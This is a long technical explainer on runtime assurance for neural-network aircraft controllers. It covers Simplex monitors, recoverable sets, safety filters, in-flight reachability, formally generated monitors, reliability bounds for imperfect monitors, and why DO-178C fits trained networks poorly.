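The idea began as a way to update software. In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wanted to change a control program while the equipment was running, even though the new version might contain faults. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, described a system that detects faults from the motion of the equipment and chooses in every sampling period which controller to use. (The name has nothing to do with the simplex method for linear programs, on which Reluplex is based.)

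Lui Sha, one of the designers, generalised the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast one. They run the fast program first, allow it only to rearrange the list, and do a quick check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list.

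A flight computer can check whether the aircraft would still be recoverable after carrying out a command. It usually can't check whether the command is correct, because nobody can say which elevator movement is the right one. In Sha's scheme, the system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts every other command without knowing whether it is correct.

Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) use the same design in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, which puts a simplex layer at the base of a plan for vehicles that use large AI models.

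### The parts

A simplex system around a neural network has four parts that engineers must be able to trust:

- Trusted inputs, such as height, speed and attitude. They must not depend on the network, and a faulty sensor can mislead the monitor.
- A monitor, which uses these inputs to decide whether the fallback could still rescue the aircraft.
- A switch, which sends either the network's command or the fallback's command to the control surfaces.
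- A fallback controller, which calculates its own command continuously so that it is ready to take over.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fallback. A recovery controller performs a short manoeuvre, such as a pull-up, and then returns control. A reversionary controller is a simpler autopilot that completes the rest of the flight, perhaps less efficiently.

Engineers must also keep faults in the network's software from spreading to the trusted parts. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run in every control cycle. If all the programs share one operating system and it crashes, even a correct fallback cannot run.

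### The safe set and the recoverable set

Let φ(x) be a number that is at least zero when the aircraft is within its limits in state x. For ground avoidance, φ can simply be the height above the ground. The safe set is

S = {x : φ(x) ≥ 0}.

Now let Φ(t; x) be the state after t seconds if the fallback flies the aircraft from state x. The recoverable set is

R = {x : Φ(t; x) is in S for every t ≥ 0}.

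Every recoverable state is also safe, as setting t = 0 shows. And if the fallback starts in R it stays in R, because the rest of a safe path is itself a safe path. (Hobbs and colleagues call S the constraint set and use "safe set" for R.)

For the sinking aircraft from the first section, S contains every state with height h above zero. R contains only the states with h ≥ w²/10, the height needed to pull up from a sink rate w. At 60 metres and a sink rate of 30 metres per second, the aircraft is in S but not in R. Even with an immediate full pull-up, it hits the ground at about 17 metres per second.

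A monitor that checks only S gives no warning until the aircraft reaches the ground. A fixed alarm height works better, but no single height suits every sink rate. An alarm at 90 metres is just in time if the aircraft is sinking at 30 metres per second. At 40 metres per second the pull-up needs 160 metres, so the alarm comes too late. At 10 metres per second the pull-up needs only 10 metres, so the alarm interrupts a harmless descent.

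The recoverable set R depends on the fallback. With the weaker pull-up of a heavily loaded aircraft, R shrinks to the states with h ≥ w²/8. A stronger or better-designed fallback enlarges R and gives the network more freedom. R can grow no larger than the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some controller could keep the aircraft safe.

### The switching rule

It isn't enough to switch when the aircraft leaves R, because by then the fallback can no longer guarantee a rescue. The monitor has to look ahead, and how far depends on its timing. Suppose it checks every Δ seconds, and the fallback takes another δ seconds to gain control after the monitor orders a switch. If the monitor leaves the network in charge now, it can next order a switch in Δ seconds, and the fallback takes over after Δ + δ seconds. The rule is therefore:

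Leave the network in charge only if every state the aircraft could reach within the next Δ + δ seconds is in R.

The argument that this keeps the aircraft safe goes from one check to the next:

1. The flight starts in a state that passes the check.
2. After a check that passes, the aircraft stays in R, and so in S, for at least Δ + δ seconds.
3. If the next check also passes, step 2 applies again.
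4. If it fails, the fallback gains control δ seconds later. The previous check covered that moment, so the aircraft is still in R, and the fallback keeps it in S from then on.

The argument depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model, on the timing and on the measured state, but not on what the network computes.

"Every state the aircraft could reach" can mean two things. The stricter version assumes that the network will give the worst possible command until the fallback takes over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) uses this version for groups of robots. It describes R with a barrier function. The monitor calculates the most that the function's value could fall before the next check, and switches to the fallback if the current value is smaller than that.

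In the more permissive version, the monitor intercepts each command before it reaches the control surfaces and predicts the result of that command alone. Hobbs and colleagues call this a probe step. If the predicted state is in R, the command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback's command replaces it in the same cycle. This lets the network fly closer to the boundary, provided the aircraft responds as predicted.

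### Pulling out of a dive

Suppose a network has put a fast aircraft into a 20-degree dive at 200 metres per second, and the fallback is a 5 g pull-up with the wings level. In a 5 g pull-up, the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. One of the five supports the weight, which leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upwards. At constant speed, the path is roughly a circle of radius

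r = v² / ((n − 1)g) = 200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 metres,

where v is the speed, n is the lift divided by the weight and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Turning from a dive at angle γ to level flight loses a height of

r(1 − cos γ) = 1,020 × (1 − cos 20°) ≈ 61 metres.

The aircraft also descends while the monitor and the fallback react, losing 200 × sin 20° ≈ 68 metres every second at this speed and angle. If the total delay is one second, the monitor must act by about 130 metres above the ground, and the aircraft loses more than half of that height during the delay. The delay includes the time between checks, the computing time, and the time the aircraft takes to roll its wings level, if needed, and build up to 5 g.

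The next table shows how the minimum height changes with the delay and with the strength of the pull-up.

| Pull-up | Height lost in the pull-up | Total, 0.5 s delay | Total, 1 s delay | Total, 2 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 g | 61 m | 96 m | 130 m | 198 m |
| 3 g | 123 m | 157 m | 191 m | 260 m |
| 2.5 g | 164 m | 198 m | 232 m | 301 m |
| 2 g | 246 m | 280 m | 314 m | 383 m |

An aircraft that can pull 2.5 g, about what airliner designers allow for, needs as much height with a half-second delay as the 5 g aircraft needs with a two-second delay. Shortening the delay from two seconds to half a second saves about 100 metres for both the 5 g and the 2 g aircraft, but that is a much smaller share of the total height the 2 g aircraft needs. A steeper dive increases the height lost during both the delay and the pull-up. At 40 degrees, the 5 g pull-up alone takes more than 230 metres.

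These figures are for a dive that stays at 20 degrees during the delay. Under the stricter version of the switching rule, the monitor must allow for the network pushing the nose down for the whole second. If the aircraft can push over at −1 g, the dive steepens to about 25 degrees. The aircraft then loses about 77 metres during the delay and 99 in the pull-up, so the minimum height rises from 130 to about 176 metres. Engineers could reverse some of this increase by limiting how hard the network can push the nose down near the ground.

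The monitor also needs margins for errors in the measured height, the terrain map and the strength of the pull-up. But large margins cause unnecessary interventions. For Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16s up before they hit the ground, researchers asked pilots how late a recovery had to start to not be a nuisance, and set the earliest start at 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the example dive, 1.5 seconds is about 103 metres, so a monitor that acts between 130 and 233 metres would be safe and acceptable by that standard. Annoying the pilot is not a concern when a network is flying, but each early intervention still interrupts the network's task.

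### Safety filters

A simplex switch replaces the whole command. A safety filter alters an unsafe command as little as it can. It uses the same barrier condition as the proofs in an earlier section, but those had to cover the network's command at every state. A filter checks only the current command u at the current state x:

Ḃ(x, u) ≥ −α(B(x)).

Here Ḃ is the rate at which the barrier function B would change under the command u. As before, α limits how fast B may fall near zero.

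If the network's command u_net satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on. Otherwise the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_net‖², subject to Ḃ(x, u) ≥ −α(B(x)) and the limits of the controls.

For many aircraft models, Ḃ is a linear function of the command. The problem is then a quadratic program, a standard type that software solves quickly and reliably.

The sinking aircraft shows what the filter does. Let B = h − w²/10 and α(B) = B, and let the command u be the change in sink rate per second, between −5 (a full pull-up) and +5. Then Ḃ = −w − wu/5, and the condition becomes

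u ≤ 5(B − w)/w.

At a sink rate of 30 metres per second, the filter gives these limits:

| Height | B | Largest permitted u | Effect if the network holds its sink rate (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 60 | +5 | None |
| 135 m | 45 | +2.5 | None |
| 120 m | 30 | 0 | None |
| 105 m | 15 | −2.5 | Half of a full pull-up |
| 90 m | 0 | −5 | Full pull-up |

A simplex switch that reacted instantly would leave the network's command unchanged down to 90 metres and then order a full pull-up. The filter starts at 120 metres and intervenes gradually, so the aircraft slows its descent well before 90 metres. With α(B) = 2B, the filter would start at 105 metres and act more abruptly. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle accelerating towards a wall, switching and filtering allowed it nearly the same set of states, though the filters were slightly more cautious because of α.

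The method works only if there is always a permitted command that satisfies the condition. Here a full pull-up makes Ḃ zero, which is enough whenever B is at least zero. With several limits, such as the ground below and another aircraft above, a command that satisfies one may break another. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) studied a filter around a neural-network controller for military certification. They require evidence that the filter can satisfy all its barrier functions together, and they note that it removes only the hazards its designers have written as limits. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback controller for cases where the optimisation has no solution or a disturbance has pushed B below zero.

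Researchers disagree somewhat about whether filters cause chatter, meaning rapid jumps in the command. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and say that filters avoid it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, write that filters also chatter near the boundary, where small changes in the state turn the constraint on and off, and that this wears out actuators. The choice of α probably explains much of the difference. In the example above, an error of 1 metre in the height shifts the filter's limit by only 0.17 metres per second squared, but could make a simplex switch jump between no pull-up and a full one. With α(B) = 20B, the same error would shift the filter's limit by 3.3 metres per second squared.

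Jäger and colleagues also object that the optimisation can become much harder if Ḃ is not linear in the command. Engineers may then be unable to guarantee that it finishes before the next command is due.

A third option is to blend the two controllers' commands in a weighted average, giving the fallback more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. The average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the network steers left around a mast and the fallback steers right, the average sends the aircraft straight into it. Jäger and colleagues consider blending hard to certify for this kind of reason.

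### Calculating the recoverable set before flight

The formula h ≥ w²/10 is easy to check, but few real aircraft have such a simple formula, so engineers can approximate R with a simple shape. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes a common method, in which the set is an ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ c around the desired flight condition, where the matrix P sets the shape and the number c sets the size. The monitor needs only a few multiplications to test whether the aircraft is inside.

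The ellipsoid has to fit inside the true recoverable set. If the two differ greatly in shape, the monitor takes control from the network in many states from which the fallback could still recover. A single set must also remain valid in the worst conditions the aircraft might meet, such as its heaviest load.

Jäger and colleagues reduced this waste by calculating several recoverable sets in advance. Their vehicle was a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path, and its ability to recover depended on how sharply the path curved. They proceeded as follows:

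1. Find an ellipsoid around the path within which the fallback is stable for every curvature.
2. Divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges.
3. For each range, divide the robot's states into cells and calculate the reachable set from each cell under the fallback.
4. Keep a cell if its reachable set stays within 1 metre of the path and ends in the ellipsoid. Otherwise split the cell and try again, up to a fixed number of times.
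5. While the robot is driving, estimate the curvatures it will meet during a recovery, and accept only states that are in the sets for all of them.

The same idea could apply to an aircraft's weight. If a lightly loaded aircraft were sinking at 30 metres per second, its monitor could then leave the network in control down to 90 metres. With a single set for all loads, the monitor would have to intervene at 112.5 metres.

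Jäger and colleagues also gave the robot several fallback controllers with different speeds and steering settings. The monitor lets the network keep control as long as at least one fallback could recover the robot, so the usable set is the union of their recoverable sets. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The network they tested was trained to imitate another controller, and the system kept the real robot within the limit. But the robot's error has only two state variables, its distance from the path and its heading error, and step 3 would take far longer for an aircraft with twelve.

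The monitor only had to look one step ahead when the robot behaved exactly like its model. They also used a more detailed simulator to find how much further ahead it had to look when there were effects the model left out, such as response delays.

### Calculating it during flight

The monitor can avoid storing R altogether. It only needs to know whether one particular state is in R, and it can find out by simulating the fallback from there:

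1. Predict the state after the network's next command.
2. Simulate the fallback from that state for a fixed time, such as ten seconds.
3. Check that the whole path stays in S and that it ends in a backup set, a small set of states known to be safe indefinitely. For a multirotor this could be a hover, and for an aeroplane a level circle at a safe height.
4. If both checks pass, send the network's command. If either fails, send the fallback's.

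The backup set can be small, because the simulated path connects it to a much larger set of recoverable states. A longer simulation reaches more of these states but gives errors in the model and the measured state more time to grow. Hobbs and colleagues add that the simulation checks only separate moments along the path, so the aircraft might briefly leave S between them. Smaller time steps or a margin around the limits can address this.

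The method works even if the fallback is an unverified planner. The monitor checks each escape path the planner proposes and stores those that pass. If the planner later fails to find a new path, the aircraft follows the last stored one to the backup set. The guarantee then depends on the check and on the aircraft's ability to follow the path.

A single simulated path leaves out gusts and other disturbances. To account for them, the monitor has to calculate a reachable set under the fallback each time it checks a command. This calculation starts from the current state and involves only the simple fallback, whereas the reachability calculations in earlier sections that took minutes or hours included a neural network and often a wide range of starting states.

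In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan did this on two 700-gram quadrotors flying in one vertical plane. Their model has eight state variables: each vehicle's horizontal speed, vertical speed and roll angle, and the horizontal and vertical distances between the two. The fallback controller acts like springs and dampers that hold the vehicles 1 metre apart both horizontally and vertically.

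The program encloses the reachable set in a box using a property called mixed monotonicity, which lets it separate the effects that increase each variable from those that decrease it and track the box's lowest and highest corners together. A single simulation with sixteen variables then gives a box that contains every possible outcome. The program calculates these boxes up to one second ahead, checks whether one lies entirely inside the backup set, and uses the result as the barrier function in a safety filter.

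A small computer aboard each quadrotor calculated the reachable set in under 5 milliseconds and solved the optimisation in under 1 millisecond. The whole program most often took between 2.5 and 3 milliseconds, and the control loop ran 100 times a second. In the flight test, a deliberately unsafe controller steered both quadrotors toward the same point. The filter let them approach, then held them apart on either side of it.

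The result shows that online reachability is fast enough for a small aircraft with quick dynamics, but the test was easy in other ways. The unsafe controller was a simple formula rather than a neural network, although the filter works the same way for both. Motion-capture cameras supplied accurate positions. The assumed disturbances changed linear acceleration by at most 0.0001 metres per second squared, far less than any noticeable gust would. Larger disturbances would enlarge the boxes and could leave the vehicles less room to fly.

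The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of variables, because the program evaluates the barrier function at every corner of the box. Eight variables give 256 corners. Two complete aircraft with twelve variables each would give about 17 million, unless engineers could leave some variables out or split the problem.

### Returning control to the network

After a pull-up, the monitor has to determine when to return control to the network. If it does so as soon as the check passes, the network may repeat the command that caused the intervention, and the two controllers may alternate many times a second. This wears out the actuators and shakes the aircraft. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) warns that rapid switching can also make an aircraft or robot unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own.

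Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the danger condition ends, and latched if it waits for a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground. Other latched systems wait a fixed time or until a person resets them.

One rule returns control to the network only at a wider safety margin than the one that triggers the fallback. In Mehmood and colleagues' design, the fallback takes over when the barrier function B could reach zero within one check, and the network regains control only when B could not reach zero within m checks, where m is greater than 1. Suppose this rule applies to the sinking aircraft with m = 10 and ten checks a second, and the network can steepen the descent as fast as the pull-up can reduce it. At 30 metres per second, B can fall by about 6 metres between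 checks, so the fallback takes over when B drops just below 6 metres. B stays constant during the pull-up, but the most it could fall per check shrinks with the sink rate. The network therefore regains control at a sink rate of about 3 metres per second, only 7 metres above the ground.

If the network then commands the steepest possible descent, the fallback must take over again about six checks later. The margin lasts fewer than ten checks because B can fall faster as the sink rate grows. The aircraft never leaves the recoverable set, but it could keep alternating between the network and the fallback just above the ground. A sensible release condition for this aircraft would also require a climb to a minimum height.

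Another method is to set a dwell time, a minimum time between switches. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* proposes an average dwell time, which permits an occasional quick switch if the switches are far enough apart on average. Jäger and colleagues consider a fixed dwell time too cautious. Their robot returns control to the network when its state is well inside the ellipsoid around the path, at xᵀPx ≤ αc, with α fixed between 0 and 1. A smaller α makes the robot recover further first, so the network takes longer to reach the boundary again. During a recovery, the robot may change from one fallback to another only if the new one recovers faster, so a finite number of fallbacks allows only a limited number of changes.

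## Why might it be enough to verify only the monitor and the fallback?

The case for leaving the network unproved is a short deductive argument with four premises:

1. The network takes control in a state from which the fallback can recover the aircraft.
2. The monitor orders a switch before the aircraft can leave the recoverable set.
3. The switch gives the fallback control while the aircraft is still in that set.
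4. From every state in the recoverable set, the fallback keeps the aircraft in the safe set.

If all four premises are true, the aircraft never breaks a safety limit, whatever the network commands. Even a network that output random numbers would only cause more switches to the fallback. But each premise depends on assumptions about the sensors, the aircraft model and the timing.

| Premise | Sensors | Aircraft model | Timing |
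|---|---|---|---|
| The start is recoverable | Errors in the first readings are within the stated limits | The recoverable set fits the aircraft's actual weight and condition | The monitor is running before the network takes control |
| The monitor acts early enough | Errors stay within the monitor's margin | The predicted motion covers every command and gust | The monitor never misses a check |
| The switch works in time | The fallback has valid readings when it takes over | The control surfaces respond as predicted | The handover never exceeds its time limit |
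| The fallback keeps the aircraft safe | The readings stay valid during the recovery | The pull-up is at least as strong as assumed | The fallback runs in every control cycle |

For the sinking aircraft, each assumption affects the height at which the monitor must act. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the handover takes 0.4 seconds, and the network can increase the sink rate by 5 metres per second every second. From a sink rate of 30 metres per second, the aircraft could lose 15.6 metres before the fallback takes over, and would then be sinking at 32.5 metres per second. The pull-up needs another 32.5² / 10 = 105.6 metres, so the monitor must act at 121 metres. If the height reading could be 10 metres too high, this rises to 131 metres. If the aircraft is also heavily loaded, and so pulls up more weakly, it rises to 158 metres.

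Engineers need different evidence for each premise. A check before the network takes control covers the starting state. For the monitor, they can calculate which states the aircraft could reach between checks and prove that the code meets its specification. For the switch, they have to find the longest time each program can take to run on the flight computer. The fallback needs a stability analysis or a reachability proof, along with flight tests of how the aircraft responds.

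### The NASA Langley proof

Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center proved a general version of this argument in their 2024 conference paper, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. They used PVS, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step, along with Plaidypvs, an extension for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

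The theorem involves a safety limit S, a condition M that the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, and a condition G that must hold when the fallback takes over. To apply it to a particular aircraft, engineers must prove three things:

1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. If the network flies for up to τ seconds after a check that passes, S still holds, and so does M or G.
3. If the fallback starts when G holds, S holds for as long as it flies.

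S therefore always holds. The network appears in the proof as an unspecified program, so the theorem covers any network. Engineers still have to limit what the network could do in τ seconds, for example by giving the aircraft a maximum speed.

Slagel and colleagues applied the theorem to three tasks for unmanned aircraft. In one, two aircraft fly straight towards each other, as they might between rows of tall buildings. The fallback accelerates sideways at a rate A while keeping its forward speed. The aircraft must stay more than a distance D apart, either along the route or across it. Moving sideways by D takes √(2D/A) seconds, and the gap closes at up to twice the maximum speed V. The network may therefore stay in control while the gap is larger than

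D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

With D = 50 metres, A = 4 metres per second squared, V = 20 metres per second and a check every half second, this comes to 50 + 40 × (0.5 + 5) = 270 metres. Checking only once a second would raise it to 290.

In another task, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. The network may fly the aircraft in an inner circle. In the ring around it, the fallback turns the aircraft left until it faces the centre, then flies it straight back. The ring must be as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus the diameter of the widest turn, which the aircraft makes at its highest speed. For an aircraft that flies at up to 28 metres per second and turns at 0.2 radians per second, with a check every half second, that is 14 + 280 = 294 metres. Nearly all of this width is for the turn, so more frequent checks would hardly narrow the ring.

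In the third task, one drone follows another without getting too close. The proof turned out to require an upper limit on the time between checks. The team also proved a version of the theorem in which the fallback can return control to the network.

These examples use simple equations. The circular airspace leaves out altitude and wind, and in the head-on encounter the network can change only the forward speed. The fallback takes over as soon as a check fails, so engineers would have to add any handover delay to τ. Slagel and colleagues explicitly leave aside the difficulties of industrial use. Their work shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but each manufacturer would still have to show that the premises hold for its own aircraft.

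### Generating the monitor from a specification

The Langley theorem is about equations, but the monitor on an aircraft is a program, and a programmer could easily type ">" instead of "<". Several tools reduce this risk by generating the program from a specification in a formal language.

RTLola, developed at the CISPA research centre in Germany, treats sensor readings as streams of values and calculates new streams from them. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, start with a drone that must keep away from a fixed obstacle. The main parts of the specification are:

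| Part | In plain words |
|---|---|
| `input lat`, `input lon` | Read the drone's latitude and longitude |
| `output distance` | Calculate the straight-line distance to the obstacle |
| `output closer` | Check whether the previous distance was at least as large as the current one |
| `trigger closer && distance < 0.1` | Raise an alert if that is true and the distance is below 0.1 |

Before flight, RTLola works out how many past values each formula requires. Here the monitor needs to store only one, the previous distance, so engineers know that its memory use cannot grow during the flight. The tool also finds an order in which to calculate the streams, and rejects a specification if there is no such order, as when two streams each depend on the other's current value. It can run a specification directly, translate it into program code, or turn it into a circuit on a configurable chip.

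Copilot, a NASA tool, generates monitors in C that run in constant memory and time, which makes it easier to show that every check finishes before its deadline. *Runtime Verification of Hard Realtime Systems with Copilot* (Perez, Goodloe and Dedden) reports that Copilot monitors have run on NASA flights as mission support software.

The code generator could contain a bug. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* describes CopilotVerifier, which runs alongside Copilot's compiler and produces a proof for each monitor. The proof shows that the specification and the compiled program give equivalent outputs for equivalent inputs, and that the program can crash only where the specification would also fail.

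A third tool, R2U2, uses a logic in which requirements have time limits, such as "the sink rate must start to fall within two seconds". *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, by Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, presents a Rust version of R2U2 that keeps its real-time guarantees and needs less computation. A Japanese satellite mission that used R2U2 required a provable memory limit of 200 kilobytes.

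None of these guarantees shows that the specification is right. In the RTLola example, a drone hovering near the obstacle sets off the alert although it isn't getting closer, because the comparison also accepts an unchanged distance. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, gives a specification for checking the positions that other aircraft broadcast. One rule limits the bearing error to 0.8 degrees at ranges above 14 nautical miles. The printed comparison is reversed, so a monitor generated correctly from it would raise an alarm when the error is within the limit.

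Tests on recorded flights can reveal such errors. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe running monitors with the aircraft maker Volocopter, first on flight logs, then in simulation, on the aircraft's computers and, for some monitors, in test flights. Under one of their specifications, the monitor reports a violation if a remote-control computer loses its main controller and does not change to the secondary one within 200 milliseconds. Engineers could use the same kind of check to test whether a fallback takes over in time.

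### Checking a learned certificate in flight

An earlier section mentioned Henzinger and colleagues' proposal to check a learned barrier certificate during flight instead of proving it beforehand. Their monitor receives a new state every ε seconds, and the fallback needs a warning of h seconds. At each new state, the monitor does the following:

1. Enclose every state that the aircraft could reach in the next h + 2ε seconds under any permitted command.
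2. If this region contains no unsafe state, stop until the next reading.
3. Otherwise, find where in the region the certificate's value is zero, and check the barrier condition there. The certificate is a ReLU network, so it consists of linear pieces that the monitor can check one at a time.
4. If the condition fails on any piece, call the fallback.

The extra 2ε seconds allow for the calculation and the wait for the next result. Henzinger and colleagues proved that if every calculation finishes within ε seconds, the warning comes at least h seconds before the aircraft could reach a state where the certificate fails. The monitor requires the limits on the network's commands, but not the network itself.

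They tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control command every 0.1 seconds. For a certificate with eight layers of 16 units, an offline verifier found no answer after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. It found a fault in the certificate in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Some of the additional warnings were probably unnecessary, because a longer prediction also includes more states that the satellite would never reach.

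The proof requires every calculation to finish on time, but the published times are averages. Henzinger and colleagues caution that the monitor may have to check many more pieces near the edge of the certified region, and that a fallback may not be able to act in time if the aircraft is close to that edge. The method makes the certificate take less computation to check, but a separate proof must show that h seconds is enough for the fallback.

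### If the monitor might have a fault

Engineers can never be completely sure that a monitor has no faults, so it is useful to know how much a small doubt matters. Let f be the rate per hour at which the network would break a safety limit if nothing stopped it. Let p be the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one such failure it would miss. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed that undetected failures occur at a rate of at most f × p. Their reasoning is as follows:

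1. A perfect monitor detects every failure, so a failure can go undetected only if the monitor is imperfect.
2. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.
3. The monitor either has a fault or doesn't, and this stays the same throughout the flight. Finding out which is true would not change the chance that the network fails in the next hour.
4. The two probabilities are therefore independent, and multiplying them gives the bound.

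Engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two components, because both may fail in the same conditions. Suppose a network and a monitor each fail in one situation in 1,000. Multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But if all the failures happen in heavy rain, which makes up 1% of situations, and each component independently fails in 10% of those, the individual rates are still one in 1,000, while the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times higher. The general formula adds the covariance to the product of the two rates. The covariance measures how much the components' chances of failure rise and fall together across situations, and engineers rarely know it.

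The network and the monitor may also share parts, such as a height sensor. Littlewood and Rushby add the rate m at which shared parts cause undetected failures, so the complete bound is

m + f × p.

For a passenger aircraft, suppose the total must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour and engineers allow half of this for shared parts. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly verified component. With p = 10⁻⁴, the network may fail at a rate of up to

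f = (5 × 10⁻¹⁰) / 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

By the testing arithmetic in the first section, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3/f = 600,000 hours in which the network never needs rescuing. A hundred aircraft flying continuously would need about eight months, whereas testing an unmonitored network to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take them about 3,400 years. With p = 10⁻², the requirement rises to 60 million hours, or almost 70 years for the same hundred aircraft.

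Doubts about the two limits also add up. Littlewood and Rushby cite a related result showing that engineers who are 95% confident in their limit for f and 90% confident in their limit for p can be only 85% confident in the product.

So the network's quality still matters, because the deductive argument holds "whatever the network commands" only if its premises are certain. If the network needs rescuing once every 1,000 hours, even a rescue that fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ still leaves a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The monitor's proof remains valid after retraining, but the evidence for f, the rate at which the network needs rescuing, does not, because a retrained network may fail more often. Engineers can collect that evidence with the monitor switched on by counting how often it intervenes.

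The formula has two further limits. First, it assumes that the monitor checks the right property. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines A300, working as designed, treated a real rapid roll as faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were recovering from a stall. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a property matches the real danger better in some situations than in others, so engineers must treat the match as a matter of reliability and can't include it in p.

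Second, the formula covers only failures that the monitor misses. Engineers could extend it by letting p be the probability that the monitor, the switch or the fallback has a fault. But a fallback with no programming fault may still fail in some gusts. If the network also tends to fail in strong gusts, multiplying the two rates would repeat the mistake in the heavy-rain example.

### Is the fallback any easier to verify?

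A conventional fallback is only partly easier to verify than the network. It consists of fairly short formulas, so a verifier does not have to split cases on hundreds of ReLUs. But flying a complex aircraft out of trouble may be as hard as flying it normally. The aircraft still has twelve state variables, and a grid over all of them is as impractical as it was with the network. The fallback's proof also needs an accurate model of how the aircraft responds.

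The fallback has a much narrower task, however, because it doesn't have to reach the destination, save fuel or give a comfortable ride. Engineers can also choose the conditions in which it has to work. If their proof for a pull-up covers only bank angles up to 30 degrees, they can leave steeper banks out of the recoverable set. The monitor then switches to the fallback before the network banks any further. This makes the proof easier but rules out some manoeuvres that the network could have flown safely.

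Simulating the fallback during flight, as described in the previous section, reduces the verification work further because engineers don't have to prove in advance that the fallback works from every state.

Some functions need no recovery manoeuvre. In Torens and colleagues' design, a collision-avoidance function advises a pilot who can see other traffic. If the monitor finds the position data unreliable, it can restrict the advice, for example to horizontal manoeuvres, or switch the function off. This would not work for a network that controls the elevator, because the aircraft still has to be controlled.

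The objection is hardest to answer when the network is used because conventional control isn't good enough. The neural network on NASA's F-15 was meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. If a conventional controller can't fly the damaged aircraft, its recoverable set is empty, and the monitor has nothing safe to switch to. Engineers would then have to verify the network itself or find a stronger fallback, which could be just as hard to verify.

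## What do aviation authorities require, and what credit does a monitor earn?

Even with a proven monitor and fallback, a manufacturer has to agree with the aviation authority on how much evidence the network itself needs. The binding rule for large passenger aircraft in both the US and Europe is that a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single failure. Because the rule does not prescribe how to develop software, authorities recognise industry standards as acceptable ways to meet it. A manufacturer may propose another method, but then has to convince the authority that it works equally well. Makers of learned controllers currently have to do this because the recognised software standard, DO-178C, is poorly suited to neural networks and its intended counterpart for learned components is unfinished.

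### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained network

Under DO-178C, developers refine the requirements for a system until a programmer can write code directly from them. At levels A to C, they trace every piece of code to one of these low-level requirements. They also derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run (structural coverage). Code that no test runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

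| Level | Objectives | Required structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Every condition in a decision is shown to affect the result on its own |
| B | 69 | Every decision goes both ways |
| C | 62 | Every statement runs |
| D | 26 | None |

A neural network passes the coverage test far too easily. The code for an ACAS Xu network can be a few loops that multiply, add and apply one test, `if total > 0`. A single input makes every statement run, and it makes the test come out both true and false as long as at least one of the 300 units is active and at least one is inactive. Each loop's own test is true while the loop runs and false when it ends. Because every decision has only one condition, this single run satisfies even the level A criterion, although it exercises only one of up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units.

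The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are data. DO-178C covers data files that change what a program does, and developers must show that each file is correct and complete. A reviewer can check a file of engine temperature limits by comparing each value with the engine's documents. But no document specifies what any of a network's 13,000 weights should be, and training from a different random start would produce different weights that might work equally well.

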